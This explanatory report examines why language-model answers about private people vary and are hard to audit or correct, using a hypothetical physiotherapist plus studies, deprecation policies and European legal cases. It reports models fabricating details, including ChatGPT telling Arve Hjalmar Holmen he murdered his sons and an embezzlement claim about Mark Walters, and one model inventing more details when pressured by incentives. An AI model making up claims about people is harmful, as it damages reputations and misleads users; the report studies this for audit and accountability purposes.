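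Staufer and Morehouse also checked whether GPT-4o was just giving the most common value. A model that answered "brown" for everyone's eye colour would be wrong about blue-eyed people, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common values such as blue eyes. They consider this hard to explain as naive guessing. They call the analysis exploratory because some values had only one participant, and say that name cues could still play a part. The letters "bl" could also explain the result without the model having learned anything about the person.

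In a similar test, a model would probably get Corvani's sex right and could well get her eye colour right. An employer might then trust the model's answer about her career, even though GPT-4o did much worse on that kind of fact.

### When the subject doesn't exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 names for things that don't exist. They kept a name only if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The names include medical terms, festivals, elections and disasters, but not people.

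They asked 23 models about these names and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a fabrication. The table gives four of the models' fabrication rates for invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
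| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

Most models did best when the question left open whether the thing existed. Across six models on the full set, the failure rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B named a town in New York State and gave a second name for the disaster.

Newer and larger models were not always better. Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions, and the largest Qwen 3 model did worse than another Qwen 3 model less than half its size. Llama's low fabrication rates may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain, since the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

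Even when a model abstains, its reply can include made-up information. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found that 17% included false information about something related. Qwen 3 8B, for example, replied that a train crash did not appear to be a documented event, then made up an incident in which a derailment had grounded a plane.

These results bear on Corvani because the models treated rare real things much like invented ones. Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names, but only at 0.31 with those for common names. If the same pattern holds for people, a model that readily describes invented people will also tend to describe private ones, whether or not it has learned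 anything about them. Jung and Gonen did not measure whether the fabrications stayed the same when they repeated a question.

### True facts about someone else

A consistent answer can be true of a real person but have no basis in the evidence about the person in question. In the labelling test by Wang and Song, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave ordinary people the occupations of celebrities who shared their names. It did the same with age in 14.9% of the texts that didn't mention it, and with country in 6.8%.

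Nothing in the texts supported any of the 359 labels of this kind, but 354 of them were true of the celebrity. Someone who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would therefore have rated the model almost perfect.

The model did this only when the text omitted a detail. When other texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models replaced the stated details with remembered ones in the main test. So if an employer tells a model Corvani's occupation but not her age, the model may keep the occupation and fill in the age of a better-known namesake.

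The rate for occupation rose from 17.0% to 25.7% when the instructions warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. A promised bonus for specific answers raised it to 29.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or below 0.1% throughout.

Wang and Song also tested whether a famous name could affect how a model judges a job applicant. Each model rated an applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. Some notes mentioned only hobbies, so they gave no reason to rate one applicant above another.

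| Model | Average rating, ordinary name | Change with a celebrity's name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.08 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.70 | +0.22 |

The increases are small, though Gemini's is 26% of its usual rating. Gemini's increase appeared again in a group of names that the researchers had set aside to confirm their first results. In that group, GPT's increase fell to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

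Irrelevant details also changed GPT's ratings. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised the rating by 0.19 when the note mentioned only hobbies, but lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed.

Claude gave a rating of 5 to almost every applicant whose note mentioned only hobbies. These ratings would do very well in a consistency test, but they contain no information about any applicant. An employer could still mistake a 5 for a judgement that the applicant is average, when the note gave no basis for judging.

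### Changing the name instead of repeating the question

Changing the name in a question can help show where a stable answer comes from, which repeating the question can't do. Wang and Song put different names into identical texts. Some shared a celebrity's first name or surname, some differed from the celebrity's full name by one letter, and others were unrelated. Names that shared only a first name or surname never led GPT-5.6 Luna to fill in the celebrity's details, and names that were one letter off did so about 1% of the time. Filling in those details therefore depended on recognising a particular person, not on the sound of the name.

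Each model also labeled the texts with the name hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna's two labels differed in 12.5% of cases. Using the label it gave with the name hidden whenever the two differed raised its accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%.

To ask who Teresa Corvani is, a user has to give the name, but they could ask the same question about invented women such as Teresa Corvini and Lucia Morvani. If the model answers "Italy" just as often for all three, it is probably guessing from the name. If it answers "Faenza" only for Teresa Corvani, it has probably learned something linked to that exact name, although here the fact is about the ceramicist.

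## Why is a model-made profile of a person hard to audit?

An auditor of a model-made profile has to find out which claims the model makes about a person, how often it makes them and whether they are true. The claims vary between runs, so a small sample of answers can easily miss one. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers about Teresa Corvani falsely state that she lost her licence for misconduct. An auditor who asks 50 times has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of never seeing that claim.

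If a claim appears in a share p of answers, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Share of answers with the claim | Chance that 10 answers miss it | Chance that 50 answers miss it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Under 0.01% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
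| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

The formula also shows that a claim missing from every sampled answer may still appear in others. If a claim is absent from 50 answers, it could still appear in as many as 5.8% of the model's answers, at the 95% confidence level. If it is absent from only ten, that figure could be as high as 26%.

Comparing two versions of a model takes even more answers. If a false claim appears in a share p₁ of one version's answers and p₂ of the other's, the number needed from each version is roughly

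n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate, the auditor needs 196 answers from each version. With 20 from each, the auditor would detect the difference about one time in seven. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 answers from each.

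A profile usually contains many claims, and an auditor who tests all of them is likely to get at least one false alarm. With 20 unrelated claims and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 claims keeps the overall risk to 5% at most, but it raises the number of answers needed per claim from 196 to about 370.

Collecting hundreds of answers is cheap. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when search-based models name individuals, cost about $24 at July 2026 prices. Reading the answers takes longer, and whoever checks them needs to know the truth about the person. The calculations also assume that every answer comes from the same unchanged system, which an outside auditor often can't confirm.

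### Nine obstacles to a useful audit

While developing LMP2, the tool that shows people what a model associates with their names, Staufer and colleagues identified nine obstacles, which they call frictions:

1. Technical tests often show whether a model can reveal a fact under particular conditions. They don't show what a working chatbot reliably tells people about Corvani, or what anyone could do about it.
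2. People disagree about what an audit covers. Some readers confused a model's associations with the saved "memories" that users can manage in a chatbot's settings. Others thought that guesses about a named person had nothing to do with privacy.
3. Volunteers decide what to test. They worried most about phone numbers and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% chose to check either.
4. An answer looks the same whether the model memorised it, inferred it or guessed.
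5. People share names. Adding a city or an occupation helps identify the right person, but it can also steer the model towards a stereotype.
6. A question can have several true answers, and the truth can change. Corvani might work at two clinics and have left a third in 2024.
7. Some claims are not plain facts. "Anna's father was a good cook" combines a family relationship with an opinion, and no record can settle the opinion.
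8. LMP2 works only in English and the Latin alphabet. Names carry different associations in other countries, and models handle some scripts worse than others.
9. Many chatbots search the web, so their answers depend on pages that change. Legal procedures, by contrast, often expect fixed proof of what a system "knows".

The list comes from experience with one tool, and the researchers did not measure how much each obstacle distorts results. But some of the obstacles clearly affect the count of errors. Suppose 15% of answers name the clinic that Corvani left in 2024 and another 5% name a clinic where she never worked. Two auditors could report error rates of 20% and 5% from the same answers, depending on whether they count outdated facts as errors.

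Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state which claims count, what the answers alone can establish, how much evidence is enough, and what the evidence is for. Someone who wants to understand their own results needs less evidence than someone who brings a legal complaint.

### Snapshots that disappear

An auditor can repeat a test only while the model is available. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and two dated snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Staufer and Morehouse tested both models, so other researchers will soon be unable to repeat those parts of the study through OpenAI's standard API. (OpenAI may be able to arrange continued access for some developers.)

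OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o, only three months before the shutdown.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Monperrus compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on facts about himself. Anthropic retired the first in June 2026 and will retire the second in January 2027. Requests to a retired model fail, although some cloud platforms run by other companies set their own retirement dates. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available to the public again, but gives no date.

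These periods are short compared with the length of a dispute. If an employer asked a model about Corvani in October and she learned of it the following spring, the model might no longer be available. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but an employer who uses ChatGPT or Claude is not using an open-weight model.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI offers programmers the model name "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An auditor who recorded only that name could not tell which of these models had answered.

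A more specific model name can also stay the same after a change. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images and kept their names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix probably didn't affect answers to written questions about a person.

OpenAI announced those changes, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that providers had not disclosed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the online addresses where ten providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which vary slightly even when nothing has changed. They then compared the averages of neighbouring sets of 24 readings and flagged a change only if the difference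 was far outside its normal range.

Researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 per endpoint per year. The average across all endpoints was 0.86 per year. At that rate, if changes occur at random, a six-month audit of one endpoint has about a 35% chance of including at least one change.

Nobody has confirmed that all 37 suspected changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. The method also can't show whether any of the changes would alter an answer about a person. But 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, so even someone who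 uses such a model can't assume a hosting company serves it unchanged.

A fault can also affect only some users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that reduced the quality of Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who collected 50 answers at that point would have received about eight affected ones, with no sign of which they were.

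### Hidden instructions and missing settings

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. xAI then reversed the change.

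Users could find the line because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt. Other system prompts are only partly public. In September 2026, Willison described a conversation in which Claude listed blocks of instructions that were missing from the published version. These covered memory, past chats, web search and other features, and varied with which features were switched on. Claude's account of its own instructions could be wrong in places. If it is right, an employer and an auditor could send the same question to the same model with different hidden text in front of the question.

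A system prompt can include instructions for questions about obscure people like Corvani. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that the prompts Anthropic published in 2024 allowed its two larger models to warn users of possible hallucination when a question concerned a very obscure person. An auditor who tested one of those models without that instruction might never have seen the warning.

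Auditors are also losing control of settings that once made tests easier to repeat. To test GPT-4o, Staufer and Morehouse set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed (the number that determines the random choices) and collected the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or provide probabilities. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request includes a temperature.

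A fixed seed never guaranteed identical answers. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration of its servers, and states that outputs will mostly be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then, and that longer answers generally vary more. A biography would therefore be harder to reproduce than a date of birth. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that one of OpenAI's interfaces now marks the seed as deprecated and that another, Responses, has no seed setting.

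These restrictions also make silent changes harder to detect. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, returned probabilities when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked. Their 2026 study therefore uses only the generated text. They look for inputs whose two most likely next tokens are almost tied, as in the Feynman experiment. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so they check whether both tokens still appear. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, but it works best at temperatures that the newest closed models no longer let users choose.

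When a model's weights aren't public, outside auditors can't examine them to trace why the model answered a question instead of refusing. Anthropic's researchers were able to do this kind of tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had access to its weights.

### One profile or the whole system

Suppose an employer rejects Corvani after reading a model-made profile. An auditor has to establish what the employer read, and so needs the stored question, the full answer, any web pages the model used, the date and the exact model version. With that record, the auditor can fact-check the claims in the ordinary way, and a single copy is enough.

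Asking the model again can't replace the record. If the claim about her licence appears in 10% of answers, there is a 12% chance that 20 new answers will all omit it, even if the employer saw it. If the claim does appear, the model can produce it, but the employer may have received an answer without it. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools export the questions, model, version, times and number of calls. An employer who copies only the profile's text into a personnel file keeps almost none of this information.

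A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot makes false claims about private people has a different task. One stored profile reveals almost nothing about that rate, so the regulator needs answers about many people. Repeated answers about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so they add less information than answers about new people. If an audit covers k people with m answers each, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in two answers about the same person, the answers are worth about

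km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones.

If answers about the same person have a correlation of 0.5, asking about 20 people ten times each produces 200 answers but only as much information as about 36 independent ones. Asking about 200 people once each gives the full 200 independent answers, but it can't show how much the answers about any one person vary, a limitation Li and Shi acknowledge in their NameRank study. Asking about 100 people twice each gives as much information as about 133 independent answers and lets us estimate that variation.

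Other researchers also need to check the audit, and privacy can prevent this. *Who Gets Named* provides coded data for every answer, from which anyone can recalculate nearly all the results. But it replaces the names of 26 individuals with pseudonyms and withholds the answers themselves, because they contain personal data about people who never supplied it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the coding matches the answers.

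### A minimum protocol

An audit of what one system produces about one person could follow these steps:

1. Record the facts before asking anything. For Corvani, these include her birthplace, her current and past employers with dates, and details of any known namesakes. Decide how to count outdated facts and refusals.
2. Choose a dated snapshot, switch search off and start a new conversation for each question, with no memory or saved instructions.
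3. Write five versions of the question that an employer might realistically use, such as "Who is Teresa Corvani?" and "Tell me about Teresa Corvani". Ask each 60 times, for 300 answers in total.
4. Ask the same questions about 20 synthetic names, 15 times each. Staufer and Morehouse made theirs by mixing first names and surnames of different origins, but here they should all sound Italian, or they won't reveal what the model infers from Corvani's name.
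5. Save every question and answer with the date, model version and settings, including failed requests.
6. Group the answers by meaning, count each claim and check it against the recorded facts.
7. Repeat the whole test with search on and save the pages. Repeat it again when a new snapshot appears, while the old one is still available.

The 300 answers give a 95% chance of seeing a claim that appears in 1% of them. The results for Corvani, with search off, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

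| Claim | Corvani, 300 answers | Synthetic names, 300 answers | True of Corvani? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Italy | 180 | 168 | No |
| Born in Faenza | 27 | 0 | No |
| Works as a physiotherapist | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Lost her licence for misconduct | 3 | 0 | No |
| No information given | 60 | 66 | – |

The synthetic names suggest that "Italy" is mostly a default based on the name, and that "Faenza" appears because the model confuses Corvani with the ceramicist. The model gives Corvani's profession correctly three times, but it also calls two invented women physiotherapists. Without the synthetic names, an auditor might have concluded that the model had learned something about Corvani's work.

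The misconduct claim is harder to interpret, because even if the model made it equally often about everyone, all three cases would fall in the same column a quarter of the time. The audit therefore can't show whether the claim is related to Corvani's name, but it does show that the model makes the claim about her, at a rate between 0.2% and 2.9%.

The wording of the question could matter too. Suppose 21 of the 27 answers that mention Faenza came from "Tell me about Teresa Corvani". Faenza then appears in 35% of the answers to that wording and 2.5% of the answers to the other four combined. An auditor who used only one of the other four would expect to see Faenza once or twice in 60 answers.

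If the next snapshot gave Faenza in 60 of 300 answers, chance would be very unlikely to explain the increase, but the cause would still be uncertain. The new training text might contain more about the ceramicist, or the model might abstain less often, which the last row of the table would help to show.

### Can auditors treat the variation as noise?

Pollsters and medical researchers get useful estimates from varying results by taking enough measurements. Auditors can do the same when they have a fixed snapshot, a defined set of questions and a way to check the claims. In the invented results, the rate for Faenza is 9%, plus or minus about three percentage points, and four times as many answers would halve that margin.

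Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used this approach in their work on silent changes. The probabilities they recorded were rarely identical twice, even from an unchanged model. By averaging them, they could detect changes in test models as small as one step of additional training. A good audit therefore does not need exact repetition, such as deterministic serving provides.

But the margin of three points applies only to an equal mix of those five wordings. If one employer in ten asks "Tell me about Teresa Corvani" and the rest use the other wordings, about 6% of employers will get Faenza. If nine in ten use that wording, about 32% will. Collecting more answers won't show which figure is right, because that depends on how employers ask. The chatbot's provider may know this, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Memory and hidden instructions cause the same problem, because the auditor doesn't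 know which combinations of them real users have.

Auditors can also miss rare claims, because they can't list every false claim in advance. They can estimate how much they have missed with Turing's method, which Kalai and colleagues applied to facts in training text. If 45 of the 300 answers each give Corvani a career that no other answer mentions, about 15% of further answers will give her a career the auditor hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't show whether any of those careers would harm her.

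Collecting more answers also can't correct an error that the model makes every time, and the answers describe only the system that produced them. If an employer used GPT-5 in November 2026 and the complaint arrives after GPT-5's shutdown, 300 answers from GPT-6 Astra would measure GPT-6 Astra's errors. They could not show how often GPT-5 made the claim about her licence, or whether the employer ever saw it.

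## What can the person described do about false answers that vary?

Teresa Corvani could use data protection law to demand that a chatbot's provider correct or erase what it holds about her, or she could sue for defamation. Data protection law works better for a personnel file than for a model, and two prominent European complaints about false answers have gone undecided for well over a year. German courts have moved faster, and one ruled that a provider can't avoid an order just because the answer keeps changing.

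### Rights designed for records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person. The UK kept largely the same rules when it left the EU, so Corvani has similar rights in Hull. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) describes the rights of access, rectification and erasure, which work alongside a general duty of accuracy.

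| Provision | What it gives Corvani | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data a company holds about her | The company can find it |
| Accuracy | The company must take every reasonable step to fix or erase wrong data | Each item is either right or wrong |
| Rectification | Correction of a wrong item | The new item replaces the old one |
| Erasure | Deletion, on certain grounds | Nothing remains that could produce the claim again |

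These provisions work well for a personnel file. If the file gives Corvani's birthplace as Italy, she can ask to see it and demand a correction, and everyone who opens it afterwards will see the correct birthplace, Hull. They also work for a search engine, whose index links a name to particular web addresses. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people could ask Google to remove results about them, Google processed about 3.2 million requests in five years.

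A model has no entry for Corvani's birthplace to correct. On 1 April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two conversations. The answers differed, and both had errors in details such as the date of death, so correcting one would not have corrected the other.

Correction can also be partial. If 1% of answers include the false claim that Corvani lost her licence, and 200 people ask about her in a year, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 87%. If the provider cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. The GDPR doesn't specify how low the rate must be.

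### What OpenAI could find about one person

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a request made to OpenAI in June 2023 by a person who later complained through the Dutch regulator. The person asked for all their personal data that OpenAI had used to train any model. OpenAI eventually supplied the data it held about them, but explained that its training text is unstructured and not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

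OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant was still dissatisfied in October 2024 but did not respond when the regulator later asked whether to take the matter further. The regulator therefore treated the complaint as settled, 23 months after the original request, and never ruled on whether OpenAI's search was good enough.

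A similar search might not help Corvani. If her clinic's staff page lists only a shared email address, a search for her own address won't find that page. A search for her name would also return pages about the ceramicist and the rower. And if the model made up the claim about her licence, no search of the training text will find it.

### A birth date and a murder that never happened

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has brought two complaints about false answers. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for Schrems. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop this and OpenAI replied that it was impossible. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company as arguing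 that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

The complaint also objects that OpenAI did not disclose where the false date came from. If the model was guessing, as DeepSeek did with Kalai's birthday, OpenAI had no source to disclose.

The Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. The case then went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the case as pending 19 months after filing, with no new entry since January 2025.

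The second, much more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen has never been accused of any crime, according to the complaint (noyb, 2025). But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children, and came close on the age gap between two of them. These details suggest that the model had learned something about him, though some could be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities.

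Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, and restrict its use of his data in the meantime. It also asked the regulator to consider a fine. noyb acknowledged in the complaint that OpenAI had since released a model with web search, which might be less likely to repeat the story. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports a similar response from OpenAI, that the case concerned an earlier version.

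Replacing the model may have stopped the claim, but nobody has published a test of how often the old model made it or whether the new one ever does. The Irish regulator now leads this case too. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

Italy's regulator acted more quickly, briefly banning ChatGPT in 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million after a wider investigation. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

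### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain no personal data, Corvani has no right to make a company change them. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that the weights contain none. It said that a model stores fragments of words, such as "Mü" and "ller", rather than sentences about a person called Mia Müller, and that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations that lose the connection to particular people. On this view, rights of access and correction would still apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

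Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, call these arguments misleading and in some cases wrong. GPT-4 handles "Müller" as a single piece of text, and a model represents each piece differently depending on the surrounding words, which often identify one individual. Encrypted and compressed files can contain personal data even though they are also abstract representations. A pattern of words can also be a fact about someone, as when "2008 US Presidential Election winner" makes "Obama" a likely next word.

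They concede that if a model's training data contains no Mia Müller, but the model continues her name with "has lied" because of what it has learned about other Mias and other Müllers, the sentence may not be personal data about anyone. The same reasoning could apply when a model calls Corvani Italian because of her surname.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, issued that December. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training text, or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally.

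This test suits a system that works by probability, but it applies to data used in training, and a made-up misconduct case was never part of that data. The less a model has learned about Corvani, the weaker her claim to have its weights changed, even though it may be more likely to make things up about her. Her strongest claim is against the answer itself, which even the Hamburg regulator treats as open to correction.

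No court appears to have settled the dispute for personal data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a model's weights contained song lyrics the model could reproduce, but that was a copyright case about memorised text.

### When warnings helped the provider

Defamation law deals with statements, so a court need not decide what the model's weights contain. In May 2025, a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it summarised the case correctly from text he pasted in. When he supplied a link instead, it first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a completely different summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzlement.

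The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, ChatGPT had just told Riehl that it couldn't read the document, and the new summary conflicted with the earlier one. Riehl soon worked out that the story was false. The court also ruled against Walters because he had not shown negligence or any damages he could recover. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

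An employer who asks about Corvani only once has no earlier answer to compare and no lawsuit to check. OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate, and noyb argues that by doing so the company admits it can't meet the GDPR's duty of accuracy.

In England, Corvani would not have to prove that the provider meant to defame her, but she would have to show serious harm, which is difficult if nobody believed the claim. Binns and Edwards doubt that warnings settle whether readers believe it, because people pay for chatbots, companies build them into search engines that users trust, and a reader may not know that a model wrote the text. Because the answers vary, Corvani would also need evidence that someone received the false version.

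### When changing answers did not help

Courts in Germany have been less receptive to providers' arguments. In LG Hamburg (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok had posted that the campaigning association Campact got a large share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. The regional court issued an interim injunction. It held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, and that AI authorship was no excuse. It reasoned that readers might even trust the post more because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The post was still online, so the court did not have to address what happens when an answer can no longer be found.

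In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court ruled on 28 May in a case about a publishing house and its subsidiary, which Google's AI Overviews had linked to subscription scams. The overviews had confused them with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. Searches on 20 and 26 January produced two different texts containing false claims, and a search on 10 February produced a similar text. Later overviews dropped the claims and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

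Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because the original text no longer appeared. The court disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the claims again. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Someone who makes a false statement is normally still liable even if readers could discover the truth, and an overview that users always had to check would be much less useful.

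The publishers could prove what Google had shown because they had saved copies. They did not have to list every search that might produce the claims, because the court defined the ban by the claims themselves and the overviews in which they had appeared. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

The injunction is provisional, and the court rejected two of the publishers' requests. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal. In a commentary, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Any prediction that other countries will follow the court is also commentary.

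Both sets of claimants were organisations. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the Munich court did not apply it. The September 2026 case about a local doctor, which Forrester describes, is closer to Corvani's situation.

### Which remedies last?

A provider that wants or is required to stop a false claim can choose among several technical methods, but none covers every wording and every later version of the model.

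| Remedy | Does it work for other wordings? | Does it last in later versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the name | Only if the filter recognises the form of the name | Yes, while the provider keeps the filter |
| Correcting web pages | If the search finds the corrected pages | Yes with search; recall changes only after new training |
| Retraining without her data | Yes for learned facts, but the model can still guess | Only if later training also leaves the data out |
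| Unlearning | Uncertain, and the model can still guess | Not if the next model learns from the old data |
| Editing a fact in the weights | Often, in early tests | Not if the next model starts from unedited weights |

Blocking the name is the quickest remedy. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers included the false claim that he had died. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and reported that it put a filter on his name instead. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it apparently did not do. A filter on Corvani's name would miss questions about "the physiotherapist who did the charity swim in Hull". It would also block answers about the ceramicist with the same name, just as the filter on "David Mayer" affected every David Mayer.

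Corvani can ask her clinic to add her training and registration to its staff page so that searches find better information about her, but when a false claim doesn't appear in any source, there is no source for her to correct.

Retraining a model without certain documents is effective but expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove their influence without full retraining, but it can make the model worse at other tasks. Binns and Edwards cite tests in which most of this damage came within the first 0.8 million forgotten documents. They expect forgetting little-known people to do less damage, because fewer documents mention them. But forgetting may not help such people much. A model that has lost Corvani's two pages has even less information about her, and may call her Italian more often unless it also learns to abstain.

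Editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer. In the research that Binns and Edwards describe, a model edited to give a new location for the Eiffel Tower also gave that location when the question described the tower without naming it, and a later method could insert tens of thousands of facts. Edits can make a model worse elsewhere. To edit Corvani's birthplace, the provider would have to know the right one, which would require the kind of record about her that it now lacks. Editing her birthplace would not necessarily stop a claim about her licence that appears once in a hundred answers.

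Binns and Edwards suggest combining these methods. A provider could remove people's data before training, process later requests in batches, and use filters to catch what those steps miss. They also propose prioritizing the most harmful claims, which would put Holmen's case ahead of the error about Schrems's birthday.

Unlike the technical methods, a court order like the one in Munich binds the company, so it still applies if Google replaces the system behind its overviews. But Google still needs a technical way to comply, and the threat of a penalty for each violation may lead it to show no overview at all for the publisher's name. Having no overview could hurt a company that depends on being found, though Corvani might welcome it.
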